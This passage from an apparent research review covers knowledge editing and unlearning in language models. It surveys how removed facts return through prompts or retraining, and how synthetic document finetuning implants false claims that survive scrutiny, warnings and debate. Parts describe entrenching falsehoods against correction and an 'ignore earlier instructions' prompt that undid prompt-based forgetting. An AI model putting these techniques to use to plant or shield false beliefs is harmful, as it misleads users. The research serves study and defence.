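Here p is how often the model answers the target question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are how often it answers each of the m related questions correctly. If the model always answers the target and three of four related questions correctly, and the fourth half the time, the score is (0.5)^(1/4), or about 0.84. If it always gets the fourth wrong, the score is 0.

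The data set has 2,000 facts with about eight neighbours each. For each model, Xu and colleagues took the facts it had answered correctly every time and compared the 35 per cent with the highest scores to the 35 per cent with the lowest. They showed the models remarks by other agents, and documents from sources ranging from social media to academic papers. Some of this material stated the wrong answer, while some only discussed the person or thing that the wrong answer named. The table shows the relative fall in accuracy, in per cent.

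| Model | Agents, consistent neighbours | Agents, inconsistent neighbours | Documents, consistent neighbours | Documents, inconsistent neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0 | 25.7 | 12.8 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6 | 28.8 | 14.6 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 11.3 | 22.6 | 12.3 | 22.1 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.7 | 28.3 | 11.8 | 19.3 |

Facts with consistent neighbours held up better in every case, with losses between a third and a half smaller. One failure suggests that a right answer is easier to dislodge when the model lacks a related belief that would support it. A model always answered correctly that a certain railway in Waldo County, Maine, began in Belfast, but when asked separately, it answered that Belfast is not in Waldo County. After a misleading prompt placed another stop, Burnham Junction, in that county, the model switched its answer to Burnham Junction.

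However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of consistency. Xu and colleagues had another language model rate the facts, and it rated those with consistent neighbours as better known (a median of about 7 out of 10, against 4) and easier. Popularity could explain some or all of their advantage. The score also counts only true answers about neighbours. For a false system, it would have to count answers that agree with the false account. If the same pattern holds there, a false account with many consistent details will resist correction by a prompt better than an isolated mistake. This may not hold for changes to the weights, given ROME's results on stubborn facts.

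Training can also create this kind of resistance. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on 100 facts that were new to it, so that it would keep its answer whether the prompt began with related material or unrelated web text. Under misleading prompts it then answered 60.6 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 33.4 per cent after the better of two ordinary forms of training. This method used three times as many examples, so the varied prompts may not account for all of the improvement. Xu and colleagues warn that the same technique could protect false information from correction.

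### Well-known facts as accidental victims

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, found that popular facts are vulnerable to updates aimed at something else. If popular facts were entrenched, they should survive such updates. The researchers built FactProp, a network of 432,562 facts about 100,015 people, places and other entities, and checked each fact against Wikidata. A fact counts as popular if many other facts in the network point to its answer.

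Each update replaced a true answer with a plausible false one, such as Lyon instead of Paris as the capital of France. The researchers used LoRA to train the model on 150 questions and answers about the chosen fact and 500 on other subjects. They then tested facts one to five links away from the chosen fact that the model had previously answered correctly, and calculated the flip rate, the share it now got wrong. Across all distances, the flip rate was 38 per cent for Qwen3.5-2B, 52 for Qwen3.5-9B, 34 for Qwen3.6-27B and 21 for Gemma-4-31B. In all four models, popular facts flipped more often than rare ones. Name similarity explained very little of the damage, as its correlation with flipping was only 0.05.

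Zhang and colleagues also report that updates to popular facts spread more errors, but the evidence for this is weaker. The pattern was clear only in Qwen3.5-9B, and it reversed in a further experiment on that model with ten updates of each kind, where 80.5 per cent of the tested facts flipped after updates to popular facts and 85.1 per cent after updates to rare ones.

Much of the damage also seems to depend little on links between facts. In the same experiment, the flip rate was 93.9 per cent one link away and still 74.6 per cent five links away. When the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on 100 CounterFact updates, it lost 89.9 per cent of a set of facts that shared no entities with the updates. This looks more like general forgetting than errors spreading between beliefs, but general forgetting doesn't explain why popular facts are more vulnerable.

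The contrast with Ma and colleagues is also less direct than it appears. Ma and colleagues measured visits and links for the subject of a fact, while FactProp measures how connected the answer is. The United States is the most connected entity in FactProp, so the fact that an obscure town is in the United States can count as popular. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the kind of relation may also contribute to the result.

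### Do the most extreme beliefs move furthest?

A probing experiment on false-fact training appears to be evidence against the idea that confidence protects a belief. A researcher finetuned 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 models on three false accounts, about baking, a new dwarf planet, and mathematics that varies with location. Others had written these accounts for synthetic document finetuning. A probe of the model's internal activity then scored statements from 0 (false) to 1 (true). For each account, the statements included 20 that the false claim made more likely, their negations, and 20 unrelated ones.

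The scores of related statements changed more if they started near 0 or 1 than if they started near the middle. Low scores tended to rise and high scores to fall. The rank correlation between starting score and change was −0.67 for the likelier statements and −0.39 for their negations. The gap between the models' average scores for plain truths and plain falsehoods also shrank, in the 8B model from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78.

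Regression toward the middle could produce much of this pattern. A statement may have an extreme score partly by chance, and a second measurement will then tend to be less extreme. If the scores before and after training vary equally and have a correlation of r with each other, the correlation between starting score and change will be about

−√((1 − r)/2)

even if training has no systematic effect. With r = 0.7, this gives −0.39, exactly the figure for the negations. To reach −0.67, r would have to be as low as 0.1, so chance is a less convincing explanation for the other statements.

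A weaker separation between true and false could have the same effect. If every score moves the same fraction of the way to the middle, the extreme scores move furthest. For the likelier statements, there is also a simpler explanation of why the low scores rose. The training documents supported those statements, and the ones that already scored high had little room to go up.

Chance or weaker separation should also have moved the unrelated statements, but those showed no systematic trend. This is evidence against both explanations, though it is weaker if few of the unrelated statements started near 0 or 1. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that firm beliefs are especially easy to change, but it also does not support the idea that an extreme score protects a belief.

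It is also unclear whether the falsehoods caused the loss of separation. Training on neutral dialogues and on truthful answers left the gap almost unchanged, but training on mathematical reasoning reduced it to 0.75, about as much as the false accounts did. Training on an unfamiliar kind of text may be enough to reduce the gap.

### Resistance and vulnerability as separate orders

A belief that is hard to change directly can still be easily damaged by an edit to another fact, because the damage also depends on how much the two overlap in the model's weights. Suppose that a model's answer to a well-known question leads the nearest alternative by 5 points in raw score, and that its answer to an obscure question leads by only 2. Changing the well-known answer directly takes a push of more than 5 points, compared with just over 2 for the obscure one. Now suppose that an edit to a third fact applies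 a push of 7 points, and that the overlap carries 80 per cent of it to the well-known fact and 10 per cent to the obscure one. The well-known answer loses 5.6 points and flips, while the obscure one loses 0.7 and stays the same.

In AGM theory, a belief that is hard to give up is also, other things being equal, one of the last to go when the reasoner gives up something else, because a single order determines both. The theory therefore cannot represent the example, in which the well-known fact would need a high place in one order and a low place in another. Much of the accidental damage also falls on beliefs with no logical connection to the target, which a minimal contraction would leave unchanged.

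Even when the change is deliberate, which facts resist it most depends on the method. The facts that best resisted change by a prompt were no harder than others to edit with ROME, and how abstract a fact was made a difference for MEMIT on GPT-2 but not for finetuning. There is also a formal reason why confidence can't serve as a measure of entrenchment. If a model is 90 per cent sure of each of two independent claims, it should be only 81 per cent sure that both are true, but in AGM theory a conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched half.

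An editor therefore cannot use a single ranking of the beliefs in a false system for every method. How often a claim appears in the training text roughly indicates how hard it will be to unlearn, but the risk to true beliefs needs separate tests, which should include well-known facts far from the subject. A false belief's vulnerability to accidental change does not help an editor remove it, because such a change to the belief about professional bakeries could replace 450°F with any other number.

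### Rehearsing well-known facts

Zhang and colleagues propose to limit accidental damage by having the model rehearse a small set of popular facts during an update. Their method, PopAnchor, adds a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = loss on the new fact + λ × Σ KL(original answers ‖ updated answers)

The sum runs over the rehearsed questions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the model's answer probabilities are unchanged and grows as they move away from their earlier values. The weight λ is 0.1. The table compares flip rates, in per cent, with 100 rehearsed facts of different kinds.

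| Updates and model | No rehearsal | Random facts | Rare facts | Popular facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactProp, Qwen3.5-9B | 79.8 | 74.7 | 71.6 | 68.0 |
| CounterFact, Qwen3.5-9B | 89.9 | 76.4 | 86.3 | 72.1 |
| CounterFact, Gemma-4-31B | 76.5 | 68.5 | 65.9 | 55.7 |
| MQuAKE, Qwen3.5-9B | 89.7 | 48.3 | 69.8 | 41.4 |
| MQuAKE, Gemma-4-31B | 9.3 | 35.1 | 17.5 | 6.2 |

Rehearsing popular facts worked best in every row, but in most rows the model still lost more than half of what it had known. In the last row, rehearsing random facts nearly quadrupled the damage, which is a reason not to rely on the exact figures. Each CounterFact and MQuAKE result comes from a single batch of 100 updates.

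Rehearsal also trains the model to keep its original answers, whether or not they are true. If the rehearsed questions included one about misprints in old cookbooks, training would preserve the misprint story while the editor tried to correct the temperature. Zhang and colleagues avoided such conflicts by rehearsing only facts with no path to the updated ones in their network. Someone correcting a system of false beliefs would have to leave all of its beliefs out of rehearsal, including any not yet identified.

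## How removed beliefs return

A removed belief can return in three ways. A particular prompt can bring back the old answer, the model can infer the belief again from others it still holds, or further training can restore it. The chains of questions that led from Gryffindor back to Hogwarts are an example of inference. Prompts and further training can restore a belief even if none of the model's other beliefs imply it.

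### Prompts that bring back the old answer

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain question but returns to the old one when certain text precedes the question. In their example, an edit replaces Joe Biden with Donald Trump as president. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" correctly, but it answers "Joe Biden" when the prompt begins with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

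They tried three kinds of opening text: a short Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question like the one about Biden. The table shows how often, in per cent, edited models gave the old answer on CounterFact items.

| Model and method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
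| Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ROME | 59.5 | 48.7 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MEMIT | 74.2 | 79.5 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AlphaEdit | 72.6 | 68.0 | 55.4 |

Without the opening text, the efficacy of these edits was at least 98.5 per cent. The relapse rates in the table must be higher than the rate for edits in general, because Xie and colleagues kept an item only if a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already gone back to the old answer on it. They did not use AlphaEdit to select items, so its high relapse rates suggest that the same facts tend to relapse whichever method edits them.

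Xie and colleagues also traced the relapse through the network. In the early layers, the opening text weakened the new answer at the end of the subject's name but did little to strengthen the old one. The old answer came in at the later layers, through a few attention heads, which are separate units within the attention step. When the researchers switched off the most active of these heads in a Llama-3 model edited with ROME, the old answer's average probability fell from 57 to 36 per cent and the new answer's rose from 16 to 21 per cent. The old answer was still more likely than the new one in all six combinations of model and method tested, so these heads explain only part of the relapse.

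The heads may also have copied the old answer from the opening text, which usually contained it, instead of recalling it from the weights. Repeating "Biden" could make that answer likelier even in a model that had never believed it. A fairer test would repeat a different wrong answer and check whether the model gives that one too. The shared mask that reversed most ROME edits is better evidence that the old fact survives, because a mask contains no answers. For users, though, it makes little difference whether the old answer comes from the prompt or the weights. Someone who already believes cakes should be baked at 450°F is likely to mention that temperature when asking about them, and that may be enough to bring the old answer back.

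A prompt can also undo forgetting that depends only on another prompt. In *DUET* (2026), an instruction suppressed a model's knowledge of Harry Potter. A second instruction, to ignore earlier ones, raised a score for forgotten content in its answers from 4.5 to 37.6, close to the unmodified model's 40. The researchers then trained a model to behave like the instructed one without the instruction. The same counter-instruction raised its score only from 6.0 to 7.3. A single counter-instruction is a mild test, but the result shows an advantage of changing the weights over prompting.

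### Retraining on some facts restores others

Further training poses a harder test for changes to the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, began with a strict definition of removal. If Y is the answer to a question and U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, the information is gone only when

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other. For example, if a model's belief about when the World Health Organization was founded (1948) were truly removed, nobody could work out from the weights whether the training text had given 1948 or 1949.

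Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger used an indirect test. They made a model unlearn a set of largely unrelated facts, such as the years of separate events. They then retrained it on four fifths of those facts and tested it on the rest. Any large gain on the remaining fifth must come from information still in the weights, because the retraining text doesn't supply it.

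Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on other text, RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activity on the chosen subject, and training on wrong answers. They then retrained the models. On facts from pretraining, the models reached at least 88 per cent of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger concluded that unlearning had hidden most of the information rather than removed it.

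The result was different for invented birthdays that the model had learned through finetuning. With two of the three methods, recovery was below 35 per cent, which is close to none, because a model that had never seen the birthdays could pick the right option up to 31 per cent of the time. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, Roger explains that the first version of this data set gave some names two different birthdays, and that the forgotten birthdays stopped coming back once the researchers corrected it. One reader suggested that random birthdays are easy to remove because they are isolated from other facts. Someone replied that the years of historical events seem almost as isolated, yet they returned.

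This is only one data set, but if it is typical, a false belief system that researchers implanted by finetuning may be much easier to remove permanently than one that a model absorbed in pretraining.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that the new training text need not contain any of the forgotten facts. After they trained an unlearned model on general information about the Harry Potter books, it again reproduced passages it had memorised word for word. The shared topic seemed to explain this, so Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, BLUR, with training texts at three levels of relatedness to the forgotten subject, from passages directly about it to meaningless Latin filler.

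### Why unrelated text can restore a fact

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that the form of the sentences matters more than their topic. BLUR's training texts differ in length, so one pass through a longer text gives the model more training. When they allowed the same number of training steps for every text and took the best result from each, related text lost most of its advantage. On the Harry Potter questions, even the Latin filler restored about as much of the removed knowledge as passages about Harry did.

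They then separated form from topic. Their model had learned facts about 200 invented authors and had to unlearn ten of them. The test questions asked for the full name of an author born in a certain place, usually on a certain date. One training set asked other questions about the same authors. Another asked for full names in the same wording, but about different authors. To measure similarity of form, they counted the single-character changes d needed to turn one sentence into the other:

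similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer sentence)

For example, turning "Bake cakes at 450°F" into "Bake bread at 375°F" takes 8 changes out of 19 characters, which gives a similarity of 0.58. The questions about different authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors.

With all three unlearning methods tested, training on questions in the same form restored more of the forgotten names than training on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on questions about the same authors restored no names, however long it continued, while training on questions in the same form restored names within a few steps.

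Yoon and colleagues explain this by dividing each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and a keyword, here the name. They tracked the ratio of the model's prediction error on the template to its error on the keyword. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the model was losing the template faster than the name. Training on other authors restored the template, and the name came back with it. Using unlearning to remove "Cakes should be baked at 450°F" might likewise suppress mainly the words "should be baked at", which later training on any text about bread could restore.

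In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used much smaller networks to look more closely at what happens in the weights. They trained two-layer networks to recognise several combinations of yes-or-no inputs, then erased one combination using gradient ascent, a task vector or distillation. The task vector method trains a copy of the network to recognise the target better, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one on the other combinations only. The table shows how many networks recognised the erased combination again within 60 passes through the new training data.

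| Erasure method | Trained on the erased combination | Trained on the others only | Trained on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Task vector | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Distillation | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Gradient ascent and the task vector had barely changed the direction of the original weights, whereas the distilled network had weights unrelated to them. To find out whether recovery was a random drift or a reversal, Kodama and colleagues compared the change made by the erasure, d₀, with the change made by later training, d:

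parallel fraction = ‖part of d along d₀‖ / ‖d‖

Suppose the erasure changed two weights by (−0.4, −0.3). Later training that changes them by (0.2, 0.15) has a parallel fraction of 1, because it moves the weights straight back along the same line. A change of (0.15, −0.2) has a fraction of 0, because it is perpendicular to that line. After task-vector erasure, the average fractions ranged from 0.91 to 1.00, even when the training data did not include the erased combination. The measure ignores sign, so a change that continued the erasure would also score 1, though it would hardly restore the combination.

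This reversal probably happens because different combinations share features in the network. Erasing one combination damages features that the others depend on, and training on the others repairs those features. These networks are tiny, but the explanation fits what Yoon and colleagues found, where the shared feature would be a sentence template.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives a similar rebound mathematically for language models. The theory predicts that a trained behaviour reverses more strongly if the training examples were less varied. It also predicts that training leaves a trace, so a behaviour returns faster than the model first learned it, even after other training has made it hard to see. The paper's experiments agreed with both predictions, but they tested behaviours such as refusing unsafe requests and writing with a certain sentiment.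 If facts work the same way, a model that once believed the 450°F claim would need fewer documents to believe it again than it needed the first time.

### Comparing with a model that never learned the belief

When a belief comes back after further training, the old information may have survived, or the model may have worked it out again. Yoon and colleagues checked this by giving the same further training to a model that had never been trained on the ten authors. That model recovered none of the names at any point they tested, so the names that returned in the unlearned models must have come from information left in those models' weights.

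A removed fact can return because other facts imply it. In *When Forgotten Facts Return*, Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026) studied knowledge-graph embeddings, which are not language models. These systems represent each entity, such as a person or place, as a list of numbers and use the lists to rank possible facts. Fazel and colleagues deleted a tenth of the facts and then continued training on other true facts. A model retrained from scratch without the deleted facts also began to rank some of them higher, because it could infer them from the rest of the graph.

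They therefore count only the recovery that exceeds this baseline. If U is the unlearned model's score on the deleted facts and R is the retrained model's, then

leakage = (U after − U before) − (R after − R before)

The score is the average of 1 divided by each fact's rank, so a fact in first place contributes 1 and a fact in tenth place contributes 0.1. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that further training raises U from 0.10 to 0.25 and R from 0.10 to 0.18. The unlearned model has gained 0.15, but a model with no memory of the facts would gain 0.08 from the same training, so the leakage is the difference, 0.07.

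On one standard graph, a recent method called GraphDPO had a leakage of 0.044 under its worst training schedule, which was 76 per cent of the difference between the original and retrained models before the further training. The cause resembles the one in the small networks. Deleting a fact moves the numbers for its entities, which also disturbs true facts about those entities. Further training repairs the true facts by moving the numbers back.

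For the baking system, an editor needs a baseline to tell whether the supports restored the false belief or the edit never fully removed it. The right baseline would be a model that had read everything about professional bakeries and the misprint but had never read that cakes bake at 450°F. The editor would continue training both this model and the corrected one on cookery text. If both come to answer 450°F, the supports are probably responsible, and the editor should remove them. If only the corrected model does, the old belief was still in its weights, and removing the supports might not help.

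A baseline model that was never taught the false belief is hard to build when the belief comes from pretraining, because someone has to find every document that taught it and train a large model again without them. It is much easier to build one for an implanted belief, because researchers can finetune a second copy of the model on the same account with the central claim left out.

### Where the comparison with logic ends

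In the logical version of the baking example, the recovery postulate meant that accepting *p* again brought back the belief about professional bakeries. Deeb and Roger also found that retraining on some forgotten facts restored others, but they had chosen facts that do not imply one another. Knowing the year of one event, for example, is almost no help in working out the year of another. The facts had probably been hidden in the same way, so undoing the suppression for some undid it for the rest.

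AGM theory cannot represent a suppressed fact of this kind. In AGM, a belief that is neither in the belief set nor implied by it can return only through new information. A network's weights, however, can hold a fact that no longer affects the model's ordinary answers and that none of its remaining beliefs imply. The model no longer believes this fact by the behavioural definition, but further training can make it a belief again. An editor could therefore break every kernel of *p*, and the whole false system could still return after some training on the right temperature for bread.

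Removed beliefs also sometimes fail to return when logic would lead us to expect them. One item in the training set about the same authors gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Someone who accepted this could make a good guess at the name of an author born there, but the model trained without these authors never gave any of the missing names when answering the test questions.

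### Defences against relapse and what they cost

The easiest defence is to vary the wording of whatever the model has to forget. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions before unlearning, which reduced their similarity to the later training questions from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning, the later training restored no names. The model also needed fewer steps to forget, which reduced the damage to its other knowledge. Its average score was 0.31 instead of 0.16 on the authors it should have remembered, and 0.49 instead of 0.40 on real authors. But the damage was still severe, with the model assigning an average probability of only 0.06 to correct answers about the authors it should have remembered. The later training used the original wording, so text that resembles the paraphrases might restore more.

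Fazel and colleagues instead predict how further training will change the numbers for each entity, and choose a deletion that should survive it. Their method reduced leakage by 46 to 82 per cent compared with the better of two existing methods. Three defences borrowed from work on deep networks reduced GraphDPO's leakage by at most 11 per cent. Their method took 13 seconds on the larger graph, where retraining took 240. However, it relies on each score depending on only three short lists of numbers, and a language model has no such simple structure.

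A more thorough defence is to move the model's behaviour into new weights by training a fresh model to imitate its outputs. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can give the desired outputs and still quickly relearn what was removed. The researchers trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until their outputs were almost identical, but it still relearned Korean much faster than the English model learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and imitated the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English model. They found the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division.

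In practice, nobody has a perfect model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher. The new model copied its behaviour but left most of the suppressed ability behind. It worked less well when unlearning had damaged the teacher's other skills. Training a new model is also expensive, and a variant called UNDO reduces the cost by damaging the old weights only partly before the imitation begins:

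new starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The number β sets the strength of the noise. When α is 0, the weights don't change. Raising α removes more of the old model but requires more training to repair the damage. At UNDO's strongest setting, the treated model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and took 60 to 80 per cent as much computing power to produce. These models had about 100 million parameters, though Lee and colleagues also report improvements on a more realistic test of dangerous knowledge.

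Distillation would not remove the beliefs that support the false one. The new model learns from the teacher's outputs, so if the teacher no longer treats 450°F as the right oven temperature but still believes that professional bakeries use it, the new model will learn that belief about bakeries too. It would lack the teacher's hidden copy of the original false belief, but it could infer that belief again from the supporting one.

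The remaining defence is to keep the information out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological weapons. They used a list of key terms to flag suspicious documents. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. A milder one used a small language model to review the flagged documents from the last phase of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the subject, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best defences applied after training. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities, and the filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

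Filtering's main drawback is that it cannot repair an existing model. Filtered models could also still use the missing knowledge when a prompt supplied it. *DETER* (2026) cites a finding by Rathi and Radford that filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents preserves more of what the model should know. *DETER* itself explores using the unwanted text during pretraining to make the model harder to train on that subject later.

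These filters select text by subject, which works better for removing dangerous knowledge than for removing false beliefs. A model should know about baking temperatures, and documents that refute the 450°F claim use much the same words as documents that assert it. A filter based on key terms would remove the corrections along with the false claim.

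## Training on many documents to change a whole account

Developers can train a model on new text after it has learned a falsehood, when filtering can no longer help. Synthetic document finetuning does this with many generated documents, which can cover the evidence for a claim as well as its consequences. It therefore comes closer than a single-fact edit to changing a whole account.

### From a written description to a trained model

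Slocum and colleagues start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the chosen claim is true. It gives background, supporting evidence and likely consequences. In the baking account, for example, professional bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. The process then has four steps:

1. A language model lists kinds of document that could mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, proposes specific documents of each kind, and writes them.
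2. It criticises and revises each document once.
3. The researchers put the same short tag at the top of all 40,000 documents and add 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. They finetune a chat model to predict the text of both sets, but not the tag itself.

The documents average about 500 tokens, so one claim takes roughly 20 million tokens of generated text, which cost about $80.

Models trained without the tag and the web pages often brought up the implanted subject when answering loosely related questions. For example, one model that had learned a false account of a drug for the nerve disease ALS mentioned that drug when asked how regulators assess treatments for rare neurological diseases. A model trained with the tag still learns the claim, but brings it up mainly when the tag is present.

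### Why supports and consequences change together

A single edit directly changes one answer, and related beliefs change only if the effect spreads to them. In the earlier example of a model with two weights, lowering the probability of 450°F for cakes had no effect on the misprint story because the two answers depended on different weights. Training on a document about the supposed misprint would change that belief directly. Training on other documents can do the same for the beliefs about bakeries and ovens, so the outcome depends much less on how the model stores these beliefs.

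Slocum and colleagues tested how much the variety of the documents matters. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but they applied the claim much less in related tasks and reasoning.

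The documents also worked better when they agreed with the description and stated its content directly, while their realism mattered much less. Whether the people and institutions in them were famous, invented or left out made almost no difference to what the model believed. This kind of training seems to depend mostly on how clearly and consistently the text repeats a claim, whereas a careful human reader would want to know who was behind it.

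### Twenty-four false claims

In the main experiments, Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the claims by how plausible a model should find them. The "cutoff" is the date when the model's original training text ends.

| Class | Claims | Example | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance. | Basic science or history |
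| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022. | Reports of recent events |
| After the cutoff | 5 | The United States never imposed the tariffs it announced in April 2025. | Nothing in the training text |

The 450°F claim belongs to the egregious class.

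They compared document training with AlphaEdit and with prompting. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive sets of standing instructions for each claim, and the researchers used the most effective one. To test generality, they gave the models practical tasks, questions about consequences that never mentioned the claim, and rough numerical estimates. A judge model then decided whether each answer fitted the false account or the true one. Unclear answers did not count, so the score was

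belief rate = answers fitting the false account / (answers fitting the false account + answers fitting the true one)

The belief rate excludes unclear answers, so if 30 answers out of 100 fit the false account, 10 fit the true one and 60 are unclear, the rate is 75 per cent. The judge's instructions also differed between tests. An answer without any details from the false account counted as fitting the true one in the questions about consequences, but as unclear in the estimates. Comparisons between methods on the same test are therefore more reliable than comparisons between tests.

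Prompted and document-trained models both often used the false claims in practical tasks, except for the egregious claims, and both also used them in less direct reasoning. Models edited with AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Models trained only on English documents gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, whereas the ROME and MEMIT edits that Qin and colleagues studied hardly transferred between English and Chinese.

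### AlphaEdit applied clause by clause

AlphaEdit links one subject to one new object, so it cannot take a description several paragraphs long as input. Slocum and colleagues therefore split each description into clauses and made each one a separate edit. In effect, they tried to edit every belief in a small system.

The edits often implanted one aspect of an account but not a coherent whole. In one test, someone redesigning a finance degree asked whether students should take psychology courses. The model trained on documents about Fibonacci trading recommended them, and cited the invented discoverer, the brain scans and the hedge fund. The model edited with AlphaEdit compared both options and mentioned none of these. Adding more rewordings of each clause did not consistently improve the results.

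Slocum and colleagues blame a conflict between keeping the sentence short and giving it enough context. AlphaEdit uses the model's internal activity at the last token of the subject, which also reflects the earlier words in the sentence. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is short but doesn't identify the amendment. A longer sentence does, but the edit then attaches partly to the extra words. Clauses from the same account also tend to share a subject, and Duan and colleagues found that edits interfere with one another when they do.

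The comparison is less certain because the paper describes editing a network's up-projection, its first matrix, while ROME and MEMIT edit the second. If that description is accurate, a more standard set-up might have done better. But the gap between the methods is wide, and a narrative would still be hard to fit into single sentences.

### Scrutiny, debate and longer reasoning

A model may use a claim but give it up when questioned. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked models to find the error in a text that contained the claim, and had a second model argue against it over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claims, while document-trained models mostly kept them, except for some of the egregious ones.

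After the warning about false training, the prompted model and the AlphaEdit model both answered correctly that Kansas voters had rejected the abortion amendment, but the document-trained model repeated the false claim that it had passed by 52 to 48 per cent. Document-trained models also kept many false beliefs in scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm, while models told to pretend mostly dropped theirs.

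Longer reasoning didn't consistently weaken the false beliefs either. The researchers implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and lengthened its reasoning in four ways, such as asking for 30 steps or forcing it to use a set number of tokens. In one example, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still concluded that 450°F is best. Models switched between the true and false claims while reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. These switches were usually towards the truth for egregious claims but towards the falsehood for more plausible ones.

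Coherentism is one possible explanation, since the other beliefs in the baking account still support 450°F when the model considers the alternative. Slocum and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that training in reasoning does not reward models for questioning what they firmly believe. The test also stopped at about 1,200 tokens because Qwen3-32B began to repeat itself. Newer models can reason productively for much longer, so they may do better.

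Evidence had more effect than argument. When a simulated web search returned the full true account, belief in the false one fell substantially. But a search that returned the false account shifted an untrained model's beliefs by a similar amount, so the models were probably deferring to whatever the search returned.

### Claims that contradict basic knowledge

Document training was least reliable for claims that conflict with much other knowledge. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so by the behavioural definition it only partly believed the law. Models shown the true and false accounts side by side seldom chose the false one if it was egregious.

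Before training, Slocum and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure the probability the model assigned to the false answer relative to the true one. This predicted about 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most measures (an r² of nearly 0.6). The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility predicted much less.

Most claims began to take hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, but belief in egregious claims kept rising with more. For a false claim about a programming convention, training on 40,000 different documents produced a belief rate of 80 per cent on open questions, compared with 50 per cent from the same amount of training on 2,000 repeated documents.

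Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every document saying that it was false, and in one version the warning listed the false statements. The warnings weakened only the egregious beliefs, although the model, when asked, could easily tell that the documents were unreliable. Training on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend implanted none of the beliefs. The researchers suggest that in this case the model learned to play a part, without changing what it says when it speaks as itself.

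A corrective document that repeats the 450°F claim in order to label it false might strengthen the claim. It would be safer to describe bakeries that use 350°F.

### What probes can show about belief

Behaviour alone leaves open whether a model represents an implanted claim as it represents other truths. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained a probe on 200 ordinary true and false statements. The probe takes the numbers h that describe the model's activity at the end of a statement, gives each a weight, and turns the total into a probability:

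P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

For most implanted claims, the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false. This happened with both document training and prompting. Prompted models often abandon a claim under scrutiny, so this result does not show that a model believes the claim in any lasting way.

In a harder follow-up test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and included another 20 they had not implanted. They trained probes specifically to distinguish true claims from false ones across these subjects. Each probe was trained on 59 subjects and tested on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the false claims but missed all five from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it.

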